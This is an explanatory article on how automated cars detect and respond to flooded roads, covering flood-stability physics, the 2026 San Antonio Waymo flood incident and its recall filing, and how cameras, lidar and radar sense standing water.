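# Do self-driving cars know that flooded roads are dangerous?

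## Deep water, cars and how a driving system makes decisions

A self-driving car that comes to a road under half a metre of water can stop, turn back or drive in. It is an open question whether a car that learned to drive from data will treat the water as a danger. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, detected a flooded road in San Antonio, slowed down, drove on and ended up in Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Human drivers also make this mistake. In the United States, more than 50 people a year drown after driving into hazardous water, which is over half of all flood-related drownings, according to Consumer Reports' *The Dangers of Driving on Flooded Streets*.

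What counts as deep water depends on the car and on how fast the water is moving. This section covers that physics, then outlines how driving software uses camera images to steer.

### How water disables a car

A car stays where it is on the road because its tyres grip, and the grip is proportional to the force pressing the tyres down. Water lifts the car, so less weight rests on the tyres. If the water is moving, it also pushes the car sideways. Smith, Modra and colleagues (2017), in *Vehicle Stability Testing for Flood Flows*, put the two effects into one inequality. A car is stable as long as

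$$\mu\,(W - B - L) > \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,A\,C_D\,v^2$$

The left side is the grip, where $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, $W$ the car's weight, $B$ the buoyancy, and $L$ any extra lift from water striking the underbody. The right side is the push of the current, where $\rho$ is the density of water, $A$ the area of the car's side that the water hits, $C_D$ a drag coefficient that depends on the car's shape and the flow, and $v$ the speed of the water. In still water the right side is zero, and the car comes loose only when it floats, which happens when $B$ reaches $W$. In a current it comes loose earlier, sliding with its wheels still on the road.

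Archimedes' principle gives a rough depth for floating, since a body floats once it displaces its own weight of water. Take a car of 2,200 kg whose outline, seen from above, covers 8.9 square metres (about 4.7 m by 1.9 m). That is close to the Jaguar I-PACE, one of the models Waymo uses: Jaguar's *I-PACE Technical Specification* (2023) gives an unladen weight of 2,151 to 2,226 kg and a length of 4.68 m. A cubic metre of water weighs 1,000 kg, so the car has to displace 2.2 cubic metres, and

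$$\frac{2.2\ \text{m}^3}{8.9\ \text{m}^2} \approx 0.25\ \text{m}$$

The car therefore floats once the water reaches 25 cm above its underbody. With 15 cm of ground clearance, that water is about 40 cm deep, a little below an adult's knee.

This calculation assumes a sealed box with a flat floor and upright sides. A real car has wheel arches and a motor compartment that fill with water, so it displaces less than the box and needs deeper water to float. Water also leaks into the cabin, which adds weight over time. The car's weight is uneven, so one end lifts before the other. The calculation also leaves out the weight of passengers and the force of any current.

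The box calculation gives a cautious lower estimate of the depth at which a car floats, and a very cautious one for a small car. Smith and colleagues put two real cars in a test tank, kept the cabins nearly dry, and winched the cars sideways at increasing depths, recording the force it took to break the tyres' grip. A Toyota Yaris weighing just over a tonne began to lose grip at about 0.2 m, soon after the water reached its floor, and its rear end floated at 0.56 to 0.6 m. The box calculation for the same car, with a driver, gives only 0.31 m. For a Nissan Patrol, a four-wheel drive of about 2.5 tonnes, the tank result was about 0.95 m and the box calculation gives 0.78 m. Still, 0.56 m is not a safe depth for small cars in general. In another full-scale test, *Full scale experimental investigations*, a car floated at 0.40 m, under a buoyancy force of about 11 kN, roughly the weight of 1.1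 tonnes.

The rear wheels of both cars tested in the tank lifted first, because the engine holds the front down. In a current, the back of such a car swings round on its front wheels, and the car then often rolls or slides off the road into deeper water. Neither test car was electric. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) shows that the I-PACE has its battery along the bottom of the car, so its weight is probably spread more evenly and it may not pivot in the same way.

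The force of floodwater on a car rises steeply with the speed of the flow. Smith and colleagues held a 1:18 model of a Yaris broadside to a current and scaled the forces up to full size. In water 0.38 m deep, the force on the car was about 0.6 kN at 1 m/s and 2.9 kN at 2 m/s. Doubling the speed quadruples the force, and a higher drag coefficient accounts for the rest of the almost fivefold increase. Dragging a real Yaris sideways through 0.4 m of water on the clean concrete of a tank took about 6 kN, so the current would not have moved it there. But floods leave mud and gravel on the road, and engineers usually assume a friction coefficient of 0.3, around a third of what the car seems to have had in the tank. With that much less friction, about 2 kN is enough to move the car, and a current at a fast walking pace can carry it away well before it floats.

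Water can also disable a car without moving it. An engine that sucks in water stalls, and John Ibbotson, chief mechanic at Consumer Reports, says this can happen with the water still below the bumper. An electric car has no air intake to flood, but it has many electronic parts. Volvo Cars' *Driving in water* sets a maximum depth of 45 cm at no more than walking pace, and warns of electrical malfunctions if the car stands for long with water over its sills. It also advises drivers not to stop in the water but to drive on carefully or reverse out, so stopping is the right response only before the car enters the flood.

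Hydroplaning, unlike floating, happens when a car drives fast over a thin layer of water and its tyres ride up on it. The usual remedy is to slow down, but this doesn't stop a car from floating in half a metre of water. Slowing down is therefore the right rule for most wet roads, but a driver, human or automated, needs another rule for the rare case of deep water.

### Published limits

Shand, Cox and colleagues (2011) proposed the best-known limits in *Appropriate Safety Criteria for Vehicles*, written for Australian Rainfall and Runoff, a national engineering guideline on floods. Each class of car has a maximum depth in still water and a maximum for depth multiplied by flow speed. The maximum flow speed for all classes is 3 m/s.

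| Class of car | Still-water depth | Depth × flow speed | Depth allowed at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small passenger car (under 4.3 m and 1,250 kg) | 0.3 m | 0.3 m²/s | 0.1 m |
| Large passenger car (over 4.3 m and 1,250 kg) | 0.4 m | 0.45 m²/s | 0.15 m |
| Large four-wheel drive (over 4.5 m and 2,000 kg, clearance over 0.22 m) | 0.5 m | 0.6 m²/s | 0.2 m |

For instance, a large passenger car in 0.3 m of water reaches its limit when the water moves at 1.5 m/s. The 2,200 kg car in the buoyancy example is heavy and long enough for the bottom row, but its 15 cm clearance is too low, so it counts as a large passenger car. Its limit of 0.4 m in still water agrees with the box calculation, partly by luck. Similarly, the US National Weather Service, cited by Consumer Reports, warns that 12 inches (30 cm) of water can sweep away a small car and 2 feet (61 cm) of flowing water can sweep away most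 vehicles.

Shand and colleagues called their limits draft and interim. They doubted that the limits were reliable enough to adopt permanently, because they were based on some theory and a few scale-model experiments, mostly with cars from the 1960s and 1970s. Later work has mostly supported the limits. In the tank tests, the Yaris was more stable than the limit for its class, with a depth-times-speed threshold of about 0.5 compared with the table's 0.3. Smith and colleagues still recommended keeping the limit, because there are lighter and lower cars on the road and real floods are rougher than a laboratory. *Confirmation of vehicle stability criteria* (2023) supported the Australian limits with a computer simulation and a physical model, and found that the curve can shift with the condition of the road.

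A larger gap for robotaxis is that the limits apply to stationary cars. *A New Semi-Empirical Model to Predict Vehicle Instability in Urban Flooding* (2025) describes research on the whole subject as limited and experiments on moving vehicles as recent. A car driving into floodwater may get some extra lift from its own motion, which would make the published limits too high.

Smith and colleagues discourage drivers from using the table at a flooded crossing, because murky water hides its depth and any place where the road has washed away, and even trained observers judge flow speed badly. They advise drivers to stay out of floodwater altogether. A computer could easily store the table, but it would still need the water's depth and flow speed to use it.

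### From sensors to steering

A driving system reads its sensors many times a second and outputs a path and a speed. Companies divide the system up differently, but most systems have some version of each of the following stages.

A driving system first collects data from its sensors. Cameras record images, lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Water is difficult for these sensors because its surface is reflective and hides what lies beneath. Perception software then turns the sensor readings into a description of the scene, including where the lanes run, which shapes are cars or people, and what is moving and how fast.

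The driving policy uses that description to produce the plan. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions. Engineers can write one by hand as a long list of rules, or they can have a system learn one from data, in one of two main ways.

In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce what drivers did in recorded situations. If $s$ is a recorded situation, $a$ what the driver did in it, and $\pi_\theta(s)$ what the policy would do, training adjusts the policy's internal numbers $\theta$ to make the average mismatch as small as possible:

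$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(s),\,a)\,\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures how far apart two actions are. Nothing in this formula refers to danger. If the policy comes to avoid something, it does so because the recorded drivers avoided it.

Reinforcement learning works from consequences. The policy acts, usually in simulation, and a scoring function rewards or penalises the results; training then adjusts $\theta$ to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

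$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

with $r_t$ the reward at moment $t$. Here danger can enter directly, as a penalty for crashing, say. But it enters only if the simulator produces the bad outcome and the scoring function penalises it. A simulated flood that looks like water and behaves like asphalt carries no penalty.

A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows an encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar data, working alongside a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can describe and reason about a scene. A decoder then turns the results into driving actions and predictions of what other road users will do. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that large "Teacher" models learn to drive first, and smaller "Student" models, which fit on the car's computer, learn from them. Waymo trains and tests the result in closed-loop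 simulation, where the scene responds to the car's actions. In a talk at the Embedded Vision Summit in May 2026, Chen Wu divided the work among a Driver, a Simulator that generates conditions and a Critic that measures performance against safety requirements. None of these outlines mentions floods, so they don't show whether the Simulator or the Critic covers deep water.

Some developers go further and train an end-to-end model, a single network trained as a whole to turn sensor input into driving actions. Waymo (2026) argues against relying on a pure version of this because engineers cannot easily see how such a network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made much the same case in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He is hardly neutral, since Waymo's competitors increasingly rely on end-to-end systems. But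 visibility does matter for floods, because where perception is a separate stage, an engineer can look up whether the software labelled a lane as flooded. In a single network, the same information may be present but spread across many unlabelled numbers.

A separate on-board system, called a validation layer, tests each path the policy proposes before the car follows it. The simplest design tests the path against fixed limits, such as a minimum distance to obstacles. Waymo has a validation layer, which it described in August 2026 as AI-based. Either kind will let through a path into a flood if it doesn't account for water depth and the path passes its other tests.

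The outermost stage determines whether the car should be driving there at all. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and times in which a driving system is approved to operate. Waymo's 2025 guide for emergency responders included "all rain, fog, and other weather conditions" in the domain and listed widespread snow or ice on the roadway as a limiting condition, but did not list floods as one. A company can change the domain without retraining anything. After the San Antonio incident, Waymo did so the same day through weather controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator.

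### Four abilities

"Knowing that a flood is dangerous" involves at least four abilities, and a system can have some of them without the others.

1. Noticing water: registering that the surface ahead is standing or flowing water, as opposed to dry or merely wet asphalt.
2. Judging its depth, and ideally its speed.
3. Predicting what it would do to the car: that this much water, moving this fast, would float it, push it off the road or stall it.
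4. Choosing to stop or turn back, early enough that the car halts before the water.

Human drivers can fail at one of these abilities without failing at the others. NOAA's *Better information, and more of it, can improve driver safety* describes a survey of residents of Tucson, Arizona, where streets flood every summer. Danger was the main reason people gave for not crossing a flooded road, followed by a barricade or sign. The main reason for crossing was that the car ahead had made it through. Drivers who do this are judging the depth by someone else's car instead of using the second ability, and the method fails when the car ahead is heavier or higher than theirs. The next reason was family on the other side. A driver who crosses for that reason may have predicted the danger correctly and gone in anyway, which is a failure of only the fourth ability.

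The first ability is of little use by itself. Most water on roads is harmless, and a robotaxi that stopped for every puddle would block traffic on a wet afternoon. False positives, or reports of a hazard that isn't there, can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind. Developers therefore have reason to make the system tolerate water, but this is safe only to the extent that the second and third abilities work.

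A failure at any of the four steps can look the same to a bystander. Suppose a robotaxi drives into an underpass flooded with 60 cm of water. The perception software may have mistaken the smooth surface for road, or detected water but estimated its depth at 10 cm. The system may have estimated the depth about correctly but had nothing connecting 60 cm of water with floating. Or part of the system may have rated the water as a hazard, but the policy still scored driving on above stopping in a live lane. Even if the car slows down first, a bystander learns little, because driving systems also slow down for ordinary wet asphalt.

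When a car does stop at the water's edge, the reason is also ambiguous, because it may have stopped for a barricade or a stationary car in front rather than for the water.

To tell these cases apart, an engineer needs either the system's internal records (the perception system's labels and depth estimates, and the policy's scores for each alternative) or a controlled test that changes one factor at a time, such as the same underpass with 5 cm of water and then 60 cm. The right repair depends on which case it is, because a better depth sensor will not help if the policy ignores depth, and a heavy penalty for entering deep water will not help if the perception system labels the flooded road as dry.

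## The San Antonio flood and what the recall filing says

Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio in February 2026, with a few dozen Jaguar I-PACEs. In early April, about two weeks before the flood at Salado Creek, one of the cars got stuck in high water near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. The car was empty and nobody was hurt, Texas Public Radio later reported. Neither outlet gives the depth of the water or the speed of the car, and it is not known whether the car detected the water before driving in.

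San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (11 cm) of rain on Monday 20 April (WMMO, 2026). Two flash flood warnings covered the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. That night, a second unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit, and the water carried it into Salado Creek. Waymo recovered the car near Pletz Park that Friday, after the park police let its crew onto the creekside trail.

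Waymo's first statements left it unclear how the car ended up in the water. One said it had entered a flooded road, but in another, also quoted by GovTech, a spokesman described it as "caught in the rising waters", which could mean that the water rose around it on a passable road. According to the recall report Waymo filed afterwards, the road was already flooded when the car reached it, and the car detected the water and kept going. The water may also have been rising.

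Almost everything publicly known about the car's behaviour comes from Waymo. The city's fire department took no part in the recovery, and in late April the San Antonio Express-News was still waiting for the police records it had requested.

### Recall report 26E026

Sources give different dates for Waymo's recall report on the flood, number 26E026, but this doesn't affect its content. NHTSA's files list it as submitted on 6 May 2026. The agency's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), dates it to 1 May, and some news outlets give 30 April.

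The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo put the share with the defect at 100%, meaning that all of them ran affected systems, not that all had driven into water. The production dates run from 17 March 2022 to 20 April 2026, the day of the flood. They end there because Waymo changed its limits on where and when its cars may drive that same day. The recall report doesn't give a start date for the behaviour. The two generations carry different sensors, so the inclusion of both hints at a problem in shared software rather than in one sensor, though Waymo may have included both as a precaution.

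Waymo describes the defect in one sentence: on "higher speed roadways", the car "may slow but not stop in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". "Untraversable" means that a car cannot safely cross the water. According to the filing's chronology, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" on 20 April, and Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 24 April. The chronology does not mention the McCullough Avenue car or the Waymos that got stuck with passengers aboard in a Phoenix storm the previous September.

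The phrase "in response to" ties the slowing to the water, so the car probably wasn't just slowing as it ordinarily would in heavy rain. NHTSA's summary omits that link. It describes the vehicle slowing and then driving into standing water, with no mention of detection.

"Potentially" is harder to interpret. It could describe the software's own output, such as a label for water that might be too deep or a probability below certainty, which would mean the software had made some judgement about whether the car could cross. It could also be that Waymo's staff called the water potentially untraversable after looking at the recording, in which case the software may have detected only water.

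Waymo also didn't explain why the problem would be limited to higher-speed roads. A spokesperson repeated that limitation, calling the problem "specific to higher-speed roadways" in the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. This seems to imply that the cars do stop for such water on slower streets, but Waymo didn't write that or define "higher speed". It also didn't report the depth of the water, the speed of the current, the car's speed (40 mph is the road's speed limit) or how far away the car detected the flood.

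The field for the cause is blank. By itself this means little, since Waymo also gave no cause in that field in at least three other recalls. But in those reports it explained the fault elsewhere:

- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) followed a collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Such a collision could happen when the perception system "assigned a low damage score" to a pole in the car's path and two other conditions held: the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface, and there was nothing else near the pole for the car to avoid.
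- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerned cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on too early. Waymo traced this to a software release of 20 August 2025, which had changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. The system then sometimes concluded that it was blocking the bus and should get out of the way.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerned cars that drove into freeway construction zones. Waymo put this down to giving other hazards priority, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

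The flood report has nothing comparable, most likely because Waymo was in a hurry. Its board decided on the flood recall four days after the event, on the day the crew got the car out of the creek, and without a final fix. It decided on the utility-pole recall after 15 days and on the school-bus recall more than two months after the first known case, and by then the corrected software was already in the cars. NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report once it had a remedy to describe, but didn't ask for the cause in its letter.

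### Four diagnoses that fit the words

At least four different faults could make a car detect floodwater, slow down and drive in. A simple decision rule shows how they relate. Let $p$ be the system's estimate of the probability that the lane is untraversable, $C_{\text{flood}}$ the cost it attaches to driving into such a lane, and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of stopping in traffic. Stopping is the better choice when

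$$p \, C_{\text{flood}} > C_{\text{stop}}$$

If entering deep water counts as 50 times as bad as stopping, the car should stop whenever $p$ is above 2%. If it counts as only twice as bad, the car should stop only when $p$ is above 50%. With an estimate of 30%, the car stops in the first case and drives on in the second. But a car with the first set of costs also drives on if its estimate is 1%. This sketch leaves out the option of slowing down, and nothing public shows that Waymo's software represents these quantities as separate numbers.

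The car may have detected the water uncertainly or too late. Uncertain detection would make $p$ small, which fits the word "potentially". It would also explain the slowing, since a slower car has more time to look. If detection was late, $p$ may be high, but the car no longer has room to stop. This would explain why the defect concerns faster roads, where a car needs more distance to stop. Late detection fits "proceeded at reduced speed" less well, because a car that runs out of room should brake hard right up to the water, and Waymo would then have had reason to write that it could not stop in time. If detection was at fault, the results should depend on how well the car can see the water. The same car would stop for the same water in daylight on a straight road, but fail to stop at night, in rain or just over a crest.

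Another possibility is that the system detected the water with high confidence but misclassified it as shallow. It would then slow down, as it should for a large puddle. If so, the failures should depend on how the water looks rather than on its true depth. The car would drive into 60 cm of smooth brown water, and perhaps stop at 20 cm if a half-submerged kerb or parked car showed the level. The phrase "potentially untraversable" again counts against this explanation, unless Waymo's staff chose the words later. If it was the software's own label, the software had not ruled out deep water.

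The system may instead have recognised the hazard but given it too little weight. In the rule above, this would mean that $C_{\text{flood}}$ is too low or $C_{\text{stop}}$ too high. It would also explain the faster roads, because a car that stops there is more likely to be hit from behind. If a stop on a fast road counts as five times as bad as one on a side street, the threshold rises from 2% to 10%. Slowing without stopping then looks like a compromise between the risk of driving into the water and the risk of being hit from behind. If this diagnosis is right, the car should stop more readily on an empty road than with a lorry close behind. The utility pole is a precedent, because the software also gave a low rating to the damage that an object in the car's path could do. The construction-zone report is another, because the software gave a hazard less weight than other hazards.

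The last diagnosis is that nothing in the software turned the detection into a stop. The planner may have used perception's flood label only to choose a speed. In that case it never weighs stopping against driving on, so a higher $p$ makes no difference. The car would then drive into every flood on a fast road, however deep or clearly detected, unless something else stopped it. Waymo's word "may" fits this diagnosis slightly less well, but recall reports use the word routinely. A stopping rule that existed only for slow streets would most directly explain why the problem was limited to faster roads.

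More than one of these can be true. In the construction-zone report, Waymo joined its two explanations with "and/or", even though it had by then reviewed 13 cases of cars entering such zones. KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) includes a Waymo statement about work on "additional software safeguards", which does not rule out any of the four. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) does not rule any out either, since it describes the later update as improving both flood detection and navigation.

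### Which records would settle it

Waymo could probably tell the diagnoses apart from the car's log of the last few seconds before the water. An engineer would first check the perception output to see when a water label appeared, how far ahead the water was, and how confident the system was. A label that appeared 15 m from the water's edge, or one that flickered on and off, would suggest that detection was the problem.

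If the system labeled the water early and consistently, the next thing to check is any depth estimate it made. An estimate of 10 cm where investigators later found 60 cm would show that the system detected the water but underestimated its depth. Investigators need the actual depth as well as the log, and because water from a flash flood is gone within hours, they have to reconstruct the depth from marks on the banks or from the car's sensor data.

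If the depth estimate was sound, the next place to look for the fault is the planner, which typically generates several possible paths and scores them. If one of those paths stopped short of the water but scored slightly worse than driving on, the scoring weights were wrong. If no path stopped short of the water, or the scores didn't change at all when the flood label appeared, the software was missing the link between detecting a flood and stopping for it.

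Engineers can check the answer by replaying the log in simulation with one value changed. For example, they might raise the estimated depth from 10 cm to 60 cm. If the car now stops, the depth estimate was the problem. If it still drives in, there is a fault in a later step, and they could then remove the traffic behind the car, or raise the penalty for deep water, to see whether either change makes it stop.

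KTRK, citing ABC News, reported that Waymo reviewed flooded-road scenarios after the San Antonio incident and found room for improvement. This suggests that the defect described in the recall filing appeared in several scenarios and not just that one, but Waymo has not published the review.

### How the press described the failure

News reports interpreted Waymo's sentence in several incompatible ways. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) says the software "recognised the risk" and still let the car proceed. This implies that the software either gave a known hazard too little weight or lacked a rule for it, and it excludes the other two diagnoses. That reading would be fair if "potentially untraversable" was the software's own judgement. If the software registered only water, the article overstates what it detected, since most water on roads carries little risk.

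Carscoops' *Waymo Recalls Thousands Of Robotaxis After One Got Washed Away* (2026) reports that the car detected the floodwater and continued "regardless". That word is hard to square with Waymo's account, in which the car slowed in response to the water. Like Texas Public Radio, Carscoops left out "potentially", which makes the detection sound more certain than Waymo reported.

*Waymo Issues Recall Over Flood Detection Failure* (da Costa) gives the opposite account. Its headline is hard to reconcile with the recall report, in which the car did detect the water. The article also states as fact that the software couldn't tell puddles from deadly floods. This is the depth diagnosis, which may be right, but Waymo didn't report it.

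SFist's *Glitch allows Waymos to enter flooded roads prompts probe voluntary recall* (2026) described the systems as "designed to slow down" but not necessarily to stop. Waymo reported that its cars may behave this way and called it a defect. The word "designed" would be accurate only if engineers had deliberately left out a stop on fast roads.

The recall report is evidence of only the first of the four abilities, noticing water, and only to some degree, because the distance and confidence of the detection are unknown. The car plainly failed at the fourth, stopping in time. There is no record of whether it had a usable estimate of the depth, or anything that connected deep water with losing control. There is no public evidence that the car at McCullough Avenue even noticed the water.

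## Detecting water on the road and judging its depth

How early and how confidently a car can detect a flood depends on how standing water affects light, laser pulses and radio waves. Flat water acts largely as a mirror for all three, most strongly at the very low angles from which a car's sensors view it.

### What the sensors receive

Some of the light that a camera receives from a puddle has reflected off the surface and shows whatever lies beyond the water, such as sky, trees or headlights. The rest has come up through the water and shows the road underneath, or only mud if the water is murky. Someone looking straight down at a clear puddle sees almost nothing but the road. From far away the reflection dominates, as *Water Detection Based on Sky Reflections* (Rankin and Matthies, 2010) points out in its description of a detector for off-road robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory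 (JPL).

A flooded road therefore has no fixed colour. It can be pale grey under an overcast sky and dark green under trees. At night it often looks black because the water reflects the headlight beam forward, away from the car. NASA Tech Briefs (2006) shows how this caused errors in software that sorted pixels by colour. In images of a Denver reservoir, the software labelled all the water correctly when the surface was rippled, but when it was still, the software labelled the parts that reflected trees as vegetation.

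A lidar can measure a surface only if part of its laser pulse comes back. Asphalt is rough enough to scatter the pulse in all directions, but smooth water reflects most of it away from the sensor, so the lidar records no point there. A gap in the lidar data is therefore a clue that the road is flooded. *Daytime Water Detection by Fusing Multiple Cues for Autonomous Off-Road Navigation* (Rankin, Matthies and Huertas, 2004) notes that lasers often get no return from standing water.

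A patch of road with no laser points is a weak clue to deep water, because a thin film can leave the same gap. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) modelled how a wet road bends and reflects a laser pulse, including the light that bounces between the asphalt and the water's surface before it escapes. In the real driving data they studied, wet roads were the main reason for missing points on the road, and their example of a highway with many missing points had only 0.53 mm of water on it.

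Water can also produce laser points in the wrong place. A pulse reflected off the water may hit a wall or a parked car beyond it and return by the same route. The lidar's software calculates positions as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places the object below the road. *Mapping with Reflection* (2019) describes the same error with glass, where the false point appears behind the pane. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022) describes a simulator that imitates the effect by removing points on glossy surfaces such as water and turning half of them into mirror-image "ghost" points. The simulator's developers chose that fraction rather than measuring it. In principle, ghost points could help detect water, since few other things produce a mirror image of a car below the road.

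For radar, the difficulty is that dry asphalt looks much like water. Automotive radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm, according to *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (2020), and a surface that is smooth compared with the wavelength reflects like a mirror. How smooth it has to be depends on the angle. A common rule of thumb, the Rayleigh criterion, counts a surface as smooth if its bumps are lower than

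$$\frac{\lambda}{8 \sin\gamma}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $\gamma$ the angle between the beam and the surface. For a radar 2 m above the road and 49 m from the water, $\gamma$ is 2.3° and the limit is about 12 mm. Ripples a centimetre high are below it, but so is the texture of ordinary asphalt. The radar should get a weak echo from both, and a weak echo then reveals little. Lidar doesn't have this problem, since its wavelength is around a thousandth of a millimetre and asphalt is very rough on that scale.

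Floods usually come with rain, which weakens the signals further. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) puts the loss in heavy rain (25 mm an hour) at about 10 dB per kilometre for 77 GHz radar and 35 dB per kilometre for 905 nm lidar. On a round trip to a surface 49 m away, the radar signal would lose about a fifth of its power and the lidar signal slightly more than half. Water on the radar's cover can also bend the beam, and spray from other cars may cause false positives. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) lists both effects, but also cites a test in which most spray droplets were too small to send back an echo.

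Rain makes the whole road dark and shiny, so cameras have more trouble picking out the edge of a flood. But rain can also help, because drops roughen the water's surface and the software in Denver did better with rippled water than with still water.

Waymo's cars carry all three kinds of sensor, with automatic cleaning and heating. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) explains that the software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and that the car adjusts its speed and braking when it detects low traction. The post is mainly about winter and doesn't mention standing water or its depth. Low traction also can't warn a car to stay out of deep water, because the car would detect the loss of grip only after driving in.

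### Stopping distance and the angle of view

To stop before the water, the car must detect it from at least its stopping distance away. If $v$ is the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes act and $a$ the deceleration, that distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a 0.5 s delay and braking at 4 m/s², which is firm but short of an emergency stop, a car needs about 49 m to stop from 40 mph (17.9 m/s), the speed limit on the flooded road in San Antonio. It travels 8.9 m during the delay and 40 m while braking. From 25 mph (11.2 m/s), it needs about 21 m.

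The faster car thus has to recognise the water from more than twice as far away, and from a lower angle. Fresnel's equations give the fraction of light that a smooth water surface mirrors:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{\cos\theta - n\cos\theta_t}{\cos\theta + n\cos\theta_t}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{n\cos\theta - \cos\theta_t}{n\cos\theta + \cos\theta_t}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the incoming light and the vertical, and $n \approx 1.33$ is the refractive index of water. The angle of the light inside the water, $\theta_t$, follows from $\sin\theta = n\sin\theta_t$. The two terms are for the two polarisations of light. $R$ is 2% for light travelling straight down. For a sensor 2 m above the water, $R$ is about 56% at 21 m and 78% at 49 m.

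A camera 49 m away therefore gets at most 22% of the light that would otherwise reach it from the road under the water. A lidar loses more light because its pulse has to cross the surface twice. About 22% of the pulse enters the water, and at most about 22% of the light that the road scatters back towards the car gets out. That leaves 5% or less, before any absorption in the water.

These figures assume a flat road, but floods collect in dips. If the road falls by 4% towards the water, a car 49 m from the edge is 2 m above the water, and its sensor is 4 m above it. The mirrored share is then about 60%, compared with about 44% at 21 m. The difference between the two speeds is therefore smaller than on a flat road.

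Distance also weakens the laser echo from dry road. In the formula that Hahner and colleagues use, the returned power is proportional to $\cos\alpha / R_0^2$, where $\alpha$ is the angle between the pulse and the vertical, and $R_0$ is the distance. On a flat road, $\cos\alpha$ is the sensor's height divided by the distance, so the echo falls with the cube of the distance. A dry road at 49 m returns about 8% of the power it returns at 21 m. The further away a hole in the lidar data is, the more likely it is that the road was too far away to register.

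Reflection and distance may explain why the defect in the recall concerns faster roads. But neither Waymo nor NHTSA has given either as the cause, and a low penalty for driving on or a missing stopping rule would explain it equally well. Reflection can also help detection, and some of the best early results came from software that used it to find the water.

### From NASA's ponds to flooded roads near Brisbane

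JPL worked on water detection in the 2000s because its off-road robots could get stuck in ponds or short-circuit. Rankin and colleagues looked for three signs of water in colour images. The first two were bright patches with little colour, which is how reflected sky usually looks, and areas with unusually little texture. The third came from a pair of cameras that measured distance by comparing their two views. The reflection of a distant tree appeared about as far away as the tree itself, but below the ground. The team wrote rules for combining these signs after processing 25 pairs of images from six places. Each sign alone gave false positives. For example, snow, white rocks and overexposed areas passed the colour test, and smooth dirt roads passed the texture test.

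The later sky-reflection detector was more exact. For each spot on the ground, it calculated which part of the sky a water surface there would mirror and compared the two colours. Rankin, Matthies and Bellutta tested it on three approaches to a pond, under clear, overcast and cloudy skies. It detected the pond every time the vehicle was more than 7 m from the edge, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.58%. The method works better with stronger reflections, which occur farther from the vehicle, so JPL intended it for distances of about 20 to 100 m and developed another, based on colour variation, for closer water. The sky-reflection detector also requires open terrain and visible sky. A flooded street reflects buildings, trees and traffic, and at night there is hardly any sky colour to compare.

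*3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras* (2017) describes another approach, in which a pair of cameras detects water by the polarised light it reflects. According to Fresnel's equations, this should work best at short range. If the sensor is 2 m above the road and the incoming light is unpolarised, the reflection is completely polarised at 2.7 m, about 50% polarised at 7 m, and only 7% polarised at 49 m. The method also accounts for the partial polarisation of real skylight.

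Public data on flooded roads remained scarce. The usual benchmark had 985 images of puddles, and it went offline when its storage service closed. *FRED* (Malone, Demmel and Glaser, 2026) then introduced the Flooded Road Environments Dataset, made to record conditions that ordinary driving data rarely contain. The team fitted a Renault Zoe with front and rear cameras, a 64-beam lidar and precise satellite positioning, and recorded at five sites around Brisbane, Australia, mostly after a major flood in early 2025. Mount Cotton has puddles, Pullenvale has a running stream, and Cambogan, Holmview and Dairy Creek have substantial floods. A person drove the car as close to the water as was safe, so the flooded runs mainly show the car approaching the water.

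The team also recorded dry runs at every site except Mount Cotton, driving through the places where the water had been, which makes it possible to map the bare road. According to the paper, the dry runs took place months after the floods, once the water had gone and any damage was repaired. The recording dates in the file names don't fit that account well. The flooded run at Cambogan is dated 11 August 2025, one day before the dry runs, and the flooded run at Pullenvale is dated five weeks after the dry ones. The paper doesn't explain this.

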